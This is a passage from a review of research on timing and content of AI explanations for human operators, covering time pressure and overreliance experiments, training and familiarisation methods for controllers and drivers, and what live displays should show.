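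Time pressure may have a different effect when it limits only the first look at a case, before the system gives its verdict. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer with no time limit. They changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for 10 seconds (p = 0.005).

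This small increase may reflect more frequent disagreement with the system rather than a greater readiness to defer to it. People's first answers were less accurate after only 2 seconds, so they disagreed more often with a system that was right 92.3% of the time. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Participants had been told the system's accuracy and saw no explanation for its verdicts, so they had little else to help them decide when to trust it.

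### Whether people catch the errors

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reports the experiment that best separates the effects of time pressure and explanations. In it, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews. One group received only the advice, another also saw highlighted words, and a third read an explanation written by ChatGPT. For one-third of the reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

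Haduong and Smith measured how often people used correct advice to fix a mistake, and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Without the time limit, written explanations improved both rates. With the limit, both rates fell significantly among people given written explanations (p < 0.01 for each, without correction for multiple comparisons). This suggests that they became worse at telling good advice from bad, since simply following the AI more should have led them to fix more mistakes as well as accept more bad advice.

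That conclusion is tentative, because a fuller statistical analysis found no clear effect on people's use of correct advice, though it did link both time pressure and explanations to poorer resistance to wrong advice. ChatGPT was also asked to justify whatever label a review received, so its text could sound reasonable without showing how the AI had reached its answer. Unaided, people are only about 55% accurate at this task, whereas most operators know much more about their work.

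Under the 30-second limit, participants averaged 20 seconds per review, leaving 10 seconds unused. With no limit, they averaged 30 seconds. One wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Someone anxious about a countdown may therefore stop checking the AI's decision before time runs out.

Time pressure had less effect on specialists doing familiar work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate, example images and markings on the cells it had detected. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

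The countdown did not make experts switch from a correct to an incorrect estimate more often after wrong advice. They did so in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. No group made both estimates unaided, so some of the switches might have happened without the AI.

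The average error in these cases was 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made the bias more severe. But each condition had only 19 such cases, and they varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the images, the experts' average error was 12.2 points with the AI and a countdown, and 13.6 points with neither.

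*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same 28 experts, found that they relied more on the AI when its estimate resembled their own mistaken one. Time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency, even though it increased reliance overall. Perhaps the experts had less time to compare the AI's estimate with their own.

In the face-matching experiment, wrong verdicts from the system made people less accurate at every viewing time. When the system was wrong about a pair of faces, the proportion of correct answers fell by 44% after 2 seconds of viewing and by 31% after 10 seconds. The difference between these two drops was not significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could not rule out a real effect of viewing time.

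More time does not guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake thought for longer but tended to accept more wrong advice. When Haduong and Smith threatened to deduct money for mistakes, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their performance changed little.

How people use the extra time seems to matter more. In the medicine experiment, some people under time pressure received advice at the start for some patients and after giving a first answer for others. Those most prone to overreliance averaged 70% on hard cases when they had to answer first, compared with 55% when the advice came first. This exploratory result suggests that an operator may gain more from spending a few seconds thinking independently than from spending them reading.

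### Clinicians in emergencies

Mastrianni and colleagues studied emergency care, where staff are used to making decisions quickly. They gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems a limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. For some patients, the providers had no AI support. For others, they had an AI-generated summary of the patient's information, or the summary and a recommendation that was occasionally wrong.

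Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone produced no significant improvement, but its results did not differ significantly from those with the recommendation added, so the recommendation may not account for all of the improvement. Neither kind of support slowed decisions.

The timing probably helped. The summary built up as the case unfolded, so providers could look for abnormal values and check their reasoning as they went, while the recommendation came at the end, when many had already made an initial decision. On a real ward, patients' conditions change and information arrives unpredictably, so it would be harder to know when to show the recommendation.

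Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 19 physicians about what such a display should contain. Most wanted the recommended treatment, the probability that the patient would need it, and the patient information the model had used. That information is a brief explanation that a doctor can compare with the patient. In earlier research cited by Mastrianni and colleagues, emergency physicians worried that they would not have time to study medical papers supporting an AI's suggestion.

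There is less evidence from real patients. Hua and colleagues cite reports that clinicians who use machine-learning systems see the systems as partners rather than alternatives to their own judgement. These reports do not show whether clinicians read the reasons for an alert when it arrives. A hospital could use its own logs to compare how often staff open those reasons on busy and quiet shifts, and to check whether they examine the patient before or after.

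The time available also varies widely within a hospital. Someone treating severe bleeding may have only seconds, while a nurse who receives an early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, may have time to examine the patient and review recent test results. A reason for the warning, such as "falling blood pressure and rising heart rate", could help the nurse decide what to check first.

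### Drivers and passengers

Research on automated driving seems to point the other way, because people often want explanations most when something dangerous is happening. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, summarise four such studies:

- **Koo and colleagues** found that continuous explanations could overload drivers of partly automated cars and distract them from their main task. Drivers could instead receive alerts when conditions changed substantially, a sensor failed or they had to take over.
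- **Haspiel and colleagues** found that drivers preferred an explanation just before the car acted to one afterwards.
- **Kim and colleagues** tested explanations on real roads. Users wanted them in critical and risky situations, and did not want them all the time.
- **Shen and colleagues** also found that people favoured explanations in emergencies and near-crashes.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, partly because passengers and operators have different jobs. When a car brakes suddenly, a passenger only has to understand what happened, so even a long explanation does not delay a decision. A driver who has to take over must look at the road, choose an action and carry it out.

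The kind of information the driver gets also matters. A message can describe what is happening ("Pedestrian ahead") or justify a choice ("The car chose to brake because the left lane was occupied").

| Person | Information about what is happening | Justification of a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Useful at once, especially if the car's behaviour is surprising | Can be useful at once, because the passenger does not have to act |
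| Driver who must take over | Useful at once, if brief | Usually better later, unless it reveals a hazard that affects the next action |

The exception for hazards is important because a reason for an action can also warn the operator against a different one. "Left lane occupied" is part of the reason for braking, but it also warns the driver not to swerve left. Similarly, "right turn conflicts with third aircraft" would warn a controller against a right turn.

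These studies are mostly about what people prefer, and someone may want to know why a car nearly crashed simply because it was frightening. The explanation could reassure them without improving their next decision.

### A theory of information overload

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of why the same explanation can help at one time and harm at another. It proposes that processing an explanation uses up mental resources and gradually reduces people's sense of control over their decisions (autonomy), and that people stop using the AI's help when autonomy falls below a certain level.

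In the model, A is autonomy and I is the amount of information, from 0 to 5. Autonomy changes over time according to

dA = μ(I)A dt + σA dW

where σ is the size of random fluctuations and dW is the random change at each moment. The trend, μ, depends on how much information the person receives. With the parameters that Margondai and Mouloua chose, it is

μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I²

At information level I = 1, the trend in autonomy is +0.04, so autonomy tends to grow. The trend becomes negative above about I = 1.5 and is −0.26 at I = 4. One unit of time represents about ten minutes, so the model predicts that an average person receiving information at level 4 will stop using the AI after about 25 minutes. People with greater working memory should keep using it longer.

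Margondai and Mouloua report that 5,000 simulated runs confirmed their predictions. But the simulations used the same equations as the predictions, so they tested the mathematics, not whether people behave this way. The researchers based the parameters on earlier psychological findings rather than fitting them to data from people using an AI system. They say that tests of four of their five predictions with human participants are under way.

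Margondai and Mouloua's prediction that decision quality peaks at an information level (I) of about 2 also conflicts with their published formula. The formula, 10 × I × exp(−0.04I²), peaks at about 3.5. A designer following the theory would provide a different amount of information depending on which value they used.

The theory is also a poor guide to urgent decisions. Its calculations cover a 100-minute session and don't account for other work that has to wait while someone reads. Its recommended policy provides more information as a deadline approaches, because the information becomes more valuable. A controller with 30 seconds left would have to read the extra information in that time.

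The existing experiments give the theory little support. Haduong and Smith's finding that written explanations helped only without a time limit is broadly consistent with it. But in the medicine experiment, people under time pressure relied more on advice they saw at the start, whereas the theory predicts that overloaded people will stop using the AI. Neither experiment measured people's sense of control or increased the amount of explanation during a session, so neither tested the theory directly.

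## Explanations for training and familiarisation

Operators with no time to read an explanation have to rely on what they already know about the system. They can learn this during familiarisation, when they are not managing live traffic. A course could spend a week on facts about the software, most of which would never affect a controller's decisions, so the instructor has to choose what to teach.

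### What a learner needs to know

By the end of training, a learner should know the system's goal and trade-offs, the inputs it uses, its usual strategies, where it fails, and how to recognise when it is outside its limits. The table applies this to software like that in the two-airliner example, with some invented details.

| What to know | Example | Question for the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and trade-offs | It aims for at least 7 miles of separation, even if that means a longer route | A 10-degree turn would leave 6 miles. Will it propose 10 degrees or 20? |
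| Inputs | It uses radar positions and flight plans, but can't hear the radio | A pilot has just agreed to descend. Does the software know? |
| Usual strategies | It proposes turns, small changes of altitude or speed, and direct routes | What will it propose for these two aircraft? |
| Where it fails | It often misjudges aircraft that are about to fly round a thunderstorm | Which of these four advisories would you check first? |
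| Signs that it is outside its limits | The radar data is out of date, or the conflict is more than ten minutes away | There is no warning. Are these two aircraft safe? |

The questions are about particular cases because a trainee may be able to recite a limit without applying it.

In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted information about the system as a whole, as well as the reasons for each prediction. Before using it, they wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its point of view, such as whether it tended to grade cancers severely. They compared this to knowing a colleague's standards when asking for a second opinion.

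These interviews record what experts wanted, which may differ from what improves their decisions. The team learned more when it wrote training slides for 20 pathologists who would use such an assistant. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) report in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* that ordinary accuracy figures were of little use, because pathologists didn't know how their own accuracy compared. The team therefore measured the accuracy of both the pathologists and the model, and found that the model was especially helpful in telling grade group 1 cancers from grade group 2. The slides advised pathologists hesitating between the two groups to consider the assistant's answer carefully if it was group 1, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too high.

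Nine of the 17 pathologists who completed a final survey mentioned this rule. With the assistant, those nine averaged 78% accuracy and the other eight 72% (p = 0.003). Without it, the two groups did about equally well, at 71% and 69%. The comparison was post hoc, and the more attentive pathologists may have remembered more and used the assistant better. Still, the result is some evidence for teaching a limitation as advice about what to do.

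Developers may not already have the necessary facts. Cai and colleagues initially couldn't tell pathologists how the model performed on several difficult types of tissue, because nobody had labelled those types in the data.

### Summaries made from example situations

An instructor can describe a system's usual strategies or show them in action. Nobody can watch a system handle every possible situation, so a behaviour summary contains a limited number of clips. Each clip shows a few consecutive situations and what the system did in them, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022).

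HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018, chooses the clips automatically. It works with systems that have learned by trial and error to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula for the importance of a situation s:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the future reward if it takes action a in situation s. The formula subtracts the estimate for the worst available action from the estimate for the best. If the software rates a left turn for the two airliners, the best option, at 90 and a right turn, the worst, at 20, the importance is 70. In a nearly empty sector where every option scores between 93 and 95, the importance is only 2.

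Once the summary is full, HIGHLIGHTS adds a new situation only if it is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it replaces. The summary can therefore fill up with near-identical situations. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new situation with the most similar one in the summary.

For example, a two-clip summary might contain a crossing conflict with an importance of 70 and a conflict between climbing aircraft with an importance of 40. If the simulation then produces another crossing conflict with an importance of 65, HIGHLIGHTS replaces the climbing conflict with it, because 65 is more than 40. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new conflict with the other crossing conflict. Because the new one is less important, it leaves the summary unchanged, and the trainee sees two kinds of conflict instead of one.

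*I Don't Think So* (2021) cites earlier studies in which HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people understand what an agent could do. The clips in such summaries can be short. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested other ways to choose clips in a user study, using video game clips of about five seconds with the score and remaining lives hidden so that viewers had to judge the agent by its behaviour. An instructor would have to speed up clips of air traffic because it moves slowly.

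Summaries can also mislead. *I Don't Think So* points out that a good agent and a poor one may act alike in the most important situations, so their summaries look similar. HIGHLIGHTS also depends on the system's own estimates, which is a problem for safety training. If the software wrongly rates every option near a thunderstorm as safe, the situation gets a low importance score and the summary leaves it out. An instructor would have to add such failures by hand.

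### Contrasting cases and what-if exploration

Contrasting cases are pairs that look alike but lead to different advice. An instructor might show the two airliners converging as before, where the software advises a left turn, and then add a third aircraft to the left, so that it advises a change of altitude instead. The trainee has to say what made the difference. *I Don't Think So* compares two agents by showing situations in which they would act differently. For a trainee, comparing the software with an experienced controller may be more useful.

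*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) includes a small demonstration of why contrast helps. In it, a language model wrote descriptions of groups of images for trainees. The model described a group of apple pictures as "fruit" when it saw only examples from inside the group, but as "apple" when it also saw examples from outside. Scores for other groups also improved, but by less than the margin of error, and the learner was a machine rather than a person. People could also learn too simple a rule from a few tidy pairs of contrasting examples, such as "a third aircraft means a change of altitude".

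In what-if exploration, learners change the case and watch how the advice changes. Suppose a trainee slows the northbound airliner from 480 knots to 460. By simple geometry, the two aircraft would pass about 4.4 miles apart instead of 3, so the conflict remains. At 450 knots they would pass about 5.2 miles apart, just above the minimum. If the software still proposes a turn, the trainee learns that it uses a wider margin than the rules require.

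Some people explore like this without instruction. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants sometimes tested an AI partner on moves with an apparently obvious answer, to learn how far they could use it later. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that starts from an action instead, generates situations in which the agent strongly favours it, and lets a person check whether the choice makes sense. An instructor could ask for ten situations in which the software would strongly favour a 20-degree turn.

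Beginners who explore freely may not know what to change or what to look for. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts on people who were checking AI-written plans and drafts for errors. People given prompts about the plan's assumptions judged the work most accurately, while those given what-if prompts did worst, below people given no prompt. Some of the differences between groups may be due to chance, and the task was checking one piece of work, not learning about a system. Still, the result is a reason to give trainees a short list of things to vary before letting them explore freely.

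### Practice in deciding when to rely on the system

A trainee can know how a system works without knowing how often to follow it. Mozannar and colleagues taught people this second skill directly, using a task in which they had to say whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. An AI system gave them its answer, a confidence score and a box around any traffic light it had found.

The researchers first recorded how 25 people did the task alone and with the AI. They then used an algorithm to look for groups of similar images in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A rule was worth teaching if it would reduce errors enough compared with people's existing habits. For example, if people make 14 errors on a group of images by following their habits, and would make 8 by always accepting the AI's answer, the rule "use the AI here" would reduce errors by 6. A rule that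 people already follow would not reduce errors, even if it is true.

Each lesson covered one group of images:

1. The trainee judged an image, with the AI's answer on screen.
2. The trainee learned whether they and the AI had been right.
3. The lesson described the wider group the image belonged to, advised whether to rely on the AI there, and showed more examples, along with the accuracy of people and the AI.

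At the end, trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong. In the main experiment, some participants got the lessons, some saw the same advice beside each image as they worked, and some got both. Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 images each.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 |
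| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Person with AI, live advice only | 81.4% | 8.7 |
| Person with AI, lessons and live advice | 79.9% | 7.6 |

Only the group with lessons and no live advice did significantly better than people who used the AI without either (p = 0.042). That group was also faster. A simpler course based on another algorithm's groups raised accuracy to 80.4%, but the improvement was not significant.

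The lessons had no effect in a second task, answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was about 75% with or without them. People were much worse than the AI at this task, and its written explanations often revealed that it was unsure, so the lessons may have had less to add. The method also needs a large set of cases with known right answers, but in air traffic control several instructions may be acceptable.

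In an earlier version of this training, described in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants practised on selected examples and had to work out for themselves where the AI went wrong. Only about half did so correctly, and they performed better than the rest. This is a good reason to state the general rule after the practice, as the 2023 lessons did.

### Tutorials and manuals

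Carmakers have to train drivers who may never attend a course. Forster, Hergeth and colleagues (2019), in *User Education in Automated Driving*, compared two ways of training drivers in a study of 24 BMW employees. The simulated car had an assisted mode, in which the driver must keep watching the road, and an automated mode, in which the driver can do something else until the car signals them to take over. The automated mode was available only on some roads, at limited speeds and when the car was well positioned in its lane.

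All participants read a basic description of both modes. Eight received nothing more, eight read a four-page owner's manual, and eight took a seven-question tutorial that explained what would happen after each answer, right or wrong. The training lasted at most ten minutes. Participants then drove in the simulator and switched modes on request, while an experimenter rated them from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed help).

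| Change of mode | Basic description | Owner's manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand to automated | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Driving by hand to assisted | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Assisted to automated | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Automated to assisted | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Neither the manual nor the tutorial was consistently better, and a questionnaire on participants' mental models gave similarly mixed results. Tutorial users did best on the lane-position rule for the automated mode, which one of their tutorial questions had covered. Manual readers were most certain that the automated mode was unavailable on some roads. Forster and colleagues suggest that manuals may be better for teaching abstract facts and tutorials for teaching particular tasks.

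Each group had only eight people, so the differences between the two formats are tentative. The manual also had an advantage over real ones, which can run to 500 pages, because it was only four pages long and participants had to read it. A larger simulator experiment with 80 drivers again found that education improved mental models and made it easier to switch from driving by hand to either mode, but it didn't help as much with switching between the modes.

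*Is text-based user manual enough?* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023) compared a written guide, a video and an interactive guide. People with the written guide scored lowest on strategic knowledge, and only the interactive guide improved how people took over from the car. The takeover result is a better argument for practice than a questionnaire score, because taking over is what the driver has to do.

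Learners also need the motivation to finish the course. In a thesis on driver instruction, Feinauer found that showing learners their progress increased their motivation. In a simulator study with 65 people, turning the instruction into a game also improved participants' mental models and how they relied on the car.

### Giving the same information earlier or later

Most of these experiments compared more training with less. To find out when to explain, researchers have to give people the same information at different times. *First encounters with the automated vehicle* (2023) did this with 32 people in a driving simulator. Half received the information before their first automated drive and half during it, through a tutorial. Three weeks later, everyone drove again without help.

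Both groups had adequate mental models and trusted the car. The group that learned during the drive accepted the car more readily and coped better when the automation failed without warning.

The drive was itself training, so this result doesn't support giving explanations during live operation. Nobody was in danger, and participants were tested later, without any explanations. For controllers, the equivalent would be to explain the software while trainees work through simulated traffic, instead of in a lecture beforehand. Information is probably easier to remember when the learner can connect it to something that has just happened. The study is too small, with only 16 people in each group, to show that the two methods teach equally well.

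The traffic-light experiment also compared lessons before the task with advice during it. Live advice alone brought accuracy to 81.4%, close to the 82.6% after lessons, so the experiment doesn't show that training improves accuracy more. People who had taken the lessons spent about three seconds less on each image than people who read advice as they worked, which suggests that training saves time. In the multiple-choice task, live advice alone added six seconds per question and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8%, although the fall was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

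Advance information may also affect how people react to a failure. Researchers in Germany tested this in two driving-simulator experiments. In the first, with 31 people, trust fell after the car malfunctioned, then rose again during the same drive. In the second, with 47 people, some learned beforehand that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

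| Trust, from 1 to 7 | Before the malfunction | Just after | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| With the advance information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The temporary fall in trust was significant only among people who hadn't been told about possible malfunctions. Being told about them didn't significantly lower trust at the start, which should reassure designers who worry that honesty about failures will put users off.

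The two groups in the table had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers didn't test directly whether their falls in trust differed. The informed group had also practised a stop, so any difference may be partly due to practice. Steady trust is desirable only if it is justified. A driver who knows why the car stopped safely has little reason to trust it less, but a controller should probably lose some trust in software that has just proposed a turn towards another aircraft.

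### Removing help as people learn

Fading means gradually removing help as a learner improves. In the first few cases, the instructor might give the trainee the advisory and a full explanation. Later, the trainee sees the advisory and has to explain it. Finally, the trainee sees only the traffic and has to predict the advisory. If the trainee starts making mistakes, the instructor can restore some of the help.

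One reason to do this is the expertise reversal effect, educational psychologists' term for the finding that guidance which helps novices can hinder experts. Reading why a left turn is safe saves effort for a novice who can't yet work it out, but an expert has already seen why and has to divert attention to comparing the text with what they know.

Experienced controllers who are new to the software need no explanation of why two aircraft are in conflict, but they know no more than a student about how far ahead the software predicts. A course for them should cut the explanations of traffic and keep the explanations of the software.

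Some ARTIMATION participants suggested training with rich displays and working with sparse ones. This is a kind of fading, which their trial didn't test. A proper test would train novices and experts with both full and reduced explanations, then compare their decisions after the explanations were removed.

### The danger of copying the system

Trainees who see the software's answer to every conflict may learn to reproduce it before they can judge it, as two ARTIMATION participants warned. Latent explainability would then worsen this problem, because a trainee could fluently explain an advisory that a good controller would reject.

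Inexperienced people tend to follow wrong advice more than experienced people do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, so experience protected readers only partly. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a much smaller difference in radiography, where wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified staff.

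These experiments compare novices with experts, so they don't show what happens to novices who train with AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied this in novices learning to diagnose cancer. Those who trained with AI later became better at telling its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. In one analysis, they rejected the AI's recommendation in 81% of the cases where it was wrong, significantly more often than people who had trained without it. They also did slightly better on a measure of calibration when they worked alone. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, at least for a task in which trainees can learn the right answer to each case.

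A programme can still reduce the risk by making trainees commit to their own answer before they see the advisory. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this for clinicians, along with simulations in which the AI is deliberately wrong. The wrong cases should come early, because a course that begins with several successful demonstrations could establish the system's credibility, as the mammogram experiment set out to do by making the first ten suggestions correct.

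Instructors can also show trainees how much of the work they are doing themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who used an AI assistant received a short summary after some problems of what they had asked the assistant to do and which parts of the method they had worked through. A bar showed how the work was split between learner and assistant. The paper reports that such feedback reduced how much thinking people handed over.

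### A three-stage programme for controllers

The methods above could be combined as follows for the conflict software. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the whole programme.

| Stage | What the trainee does | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own judgement | Solves recorded conflicts without the software and gives reasons, then compares the solution with the advisory and its full explanation | Meets the usual standard for the sector without the software |
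| 2. Learning the system | Studies clips and contrasting cases, varies the traffic, and predicts advisories with less and less help | Predicts at least 34 of 40 advisories in unseen cases |
| 3. Working together | Handles simulated traffic at normal speed with the operational display, including some wrong advisories and missing warnings | Accepts most good advisories, rejects the dangerous ones and notices when the software is outside its limits |

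A qualified controller could take the first test straight away and begin at stage 2. A student might spend months on stage 1.

Trainees can score well on the prediction test by stating their own plan if the software usually proposes what a controller would have done anyway. So perhaps half the test cases should be ones where the software's choice would surprise an ordinary controller. Some should be ones where the software gives no advisory, such as a conflict twelve minutes away.

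The test also has to be long enough to distinguish stronger trainees from weaker ones. A trainee who can predict 70% of advisories has about a 2% chance of getting at least 34 out of 40 right, while one who can predict 90% has about a 90% chance. If the test had only ten cases and a pass mark of nine, the weaker trainee would pass about 15% of the time.

Even a good trainee may not reach a perfect score. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites research in which people learned to predict an agent's actions after enough examples, but could never fully predict some of its behaviour. If most trainees fail on the same cases, the software may be too erratic for anyone to predict, and the instructor should report this to its developers.

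Predicting what the software will propose is also different from predicting when it will be wrong. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes the boundaries of a system's errors in what a user's mental model should cover. So the examiner could ask the trainee to mark which of the 40 advisories are most likely to be unsafe.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people the patterns in a language model's failures. They became better at anticipating its errors, but the accuracy of the person and the model together didn't improve. Because better predictions may not lead to better decisions, the programme has a third stage, in which the examiner records which advisories trainees accept and reject. If 5 of 50 advisories are dangerous, a trainee who rejects all 50 will catch every dangerous one, so the examiner also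 has to count how many of the 45 good ones the trainee rejected.

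## Explanations for live operation

A controller who has completed such a programme can predict most of the software's advisories. The live display no longer has to show how far ahead the software looks or which manoeuvres it can propose, but it must still show whatever depends on current traffic.

### What training leaves for the display

For the two airliners, a trained controller still needs five kinds of information.

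| Information | Example | Why training can't supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Both aircraft are at 35,000 feet, and the radar data is recent | It changes every few seconds |
| Intended action | Turn the northbound aircraft 10 degrees left | The software has several manoeuvres to choose from |
| Expected consequence | They pass 9 miles apart instead of 3, with no new conflict | It depends on the surrounding traffic |
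| Confidence | Lower than usual, because of a thunderstorm ahead | Training covers how reliable the software is in general |
| Departure from the expected | A change of altitude where the software would normally propose a turn | The controller would assume that the usual reasons apply |

Under Objective EXP-12, an explanation should help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate. Of the items EASA says it might contain, an instructor can cover the system's goals, the assumptions behind its training and its usual way of reasoning. The rest can change from case to case: the circumstances the system took into account, any trade-off between risk, cost and operational needs, and the sources of its data.

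Showing the data source can be especially useful because the controller may know something that contradicts it. If the display shows "flight plan 13:40" and the controller rerouted the aircraft at 13:45, the controller can tell that the software has projected the wrong route.

Operators also need to know when automation is acting. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish automation that operators can see into from automation that works invisibly in the background. Their cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers deliberately made MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down, work invisibly in the background. MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes. Invisible automation saves operators' attention, but it is reasonable only if it fails safely.

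### Whether fuller displays improve decisions

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, found that people made better use of an agent's advice when the display also showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty. The agent suggested plans for several uncrewed vehicles, and participants decided which to carry out. According to a review by Chen and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the participants were students, and the fuller displays did not slow them down or increase their reported workload.

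In a replication by Stowers and colleagues, people again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but they took significantly longer to respond as the display showed more information. The replication had moved the extra information from the map to a separate area below it, so people may have lost time looking back and forth. But the two experiments also compared different sets of displays, so the layout may not be the cause.

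Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through a small display. They understood its reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display included projections as well as reasons. The effect was modest, as the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in understanding. Adding information about uncertainty did not help further, and workload stayed about the same throughout.

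More detail can also undo a benefit. In two further experiments, participants guided a convoy while doing several other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and how old the information was, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

When participants knew nothing else about the new route, the short reason improved their choices and made them less likely to accept bad recommendations, without increasing their workload. Adding the age of the report cancelled the improvement. An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened. When participants already had information about both routes, the reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone. A reason may therefore be most useful when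 it contains a fact that the operator can't see elsewhere and can interpret easily.

Confidence information can also help operators decide where to spend their time. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues gave 12 airline pilots a NASA tool that recommended airports for aircraft unable to land at their destinations. Each pilot worked under time pressure through six scenarios with six aircraft each. The best option had at least an 80% chance of a successful first landing for half the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the rest.

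The tool showed its recommendation alone, with the probability of success, or with both the probability and the reasons behind it. The researchers recorded how often pilots looked into airports the tool had not recommended.

| Aircraft | Recommendation only | With the probability | With the probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

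The probability let pilots concentrate on the aircraft in most danger. They looked for alternatives about half as often when the risk was low, and as often as before when it was high. The reasons made no significant difference to this, but pilots reported the most trust when they had them.

The pilots also checked the weather broadcasts and landing charts behind the recommendation less often when they had the probability. They checked them for 28% to 44% of aircraft, compared with 62% to 65% when they had only the recommendation. This saved time, but the experiment couldn't show whether it was safe, because the recommended airport was always the best one by the tool's own calculations. If the tool had used an outdated weather report, the pilots who checked less would have been more likely to miss the error. Sadler and colleagues also write that pilots agreed with the tool more often when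 it was more transparent, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10).

The results from nuclear control rooms depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), based on experiments at Halden, a Norwegian research centre, concluded that transparency could be a powerful remedy for the hidden effects of automation on individual components, such as pumps and valves. It advised caution in applying the principle to systems that behave more like agents. This may be because an agent's plan takes more interpretation than a valve's status, which operators can read at a glance.

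Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed tests of the SAT model, which inspired the displays for the uncrewed vehicles and the supply robot. They found mixed results for performance and trust, mostly weak effects on workload, and little or no effect on situation awareness. Designers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels of the model, so two experiments on "level 2" may have tested different things. The model is useful as a checklist, but covering all three levels doesn't necessarily make a display better.

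### Explaining one option against another

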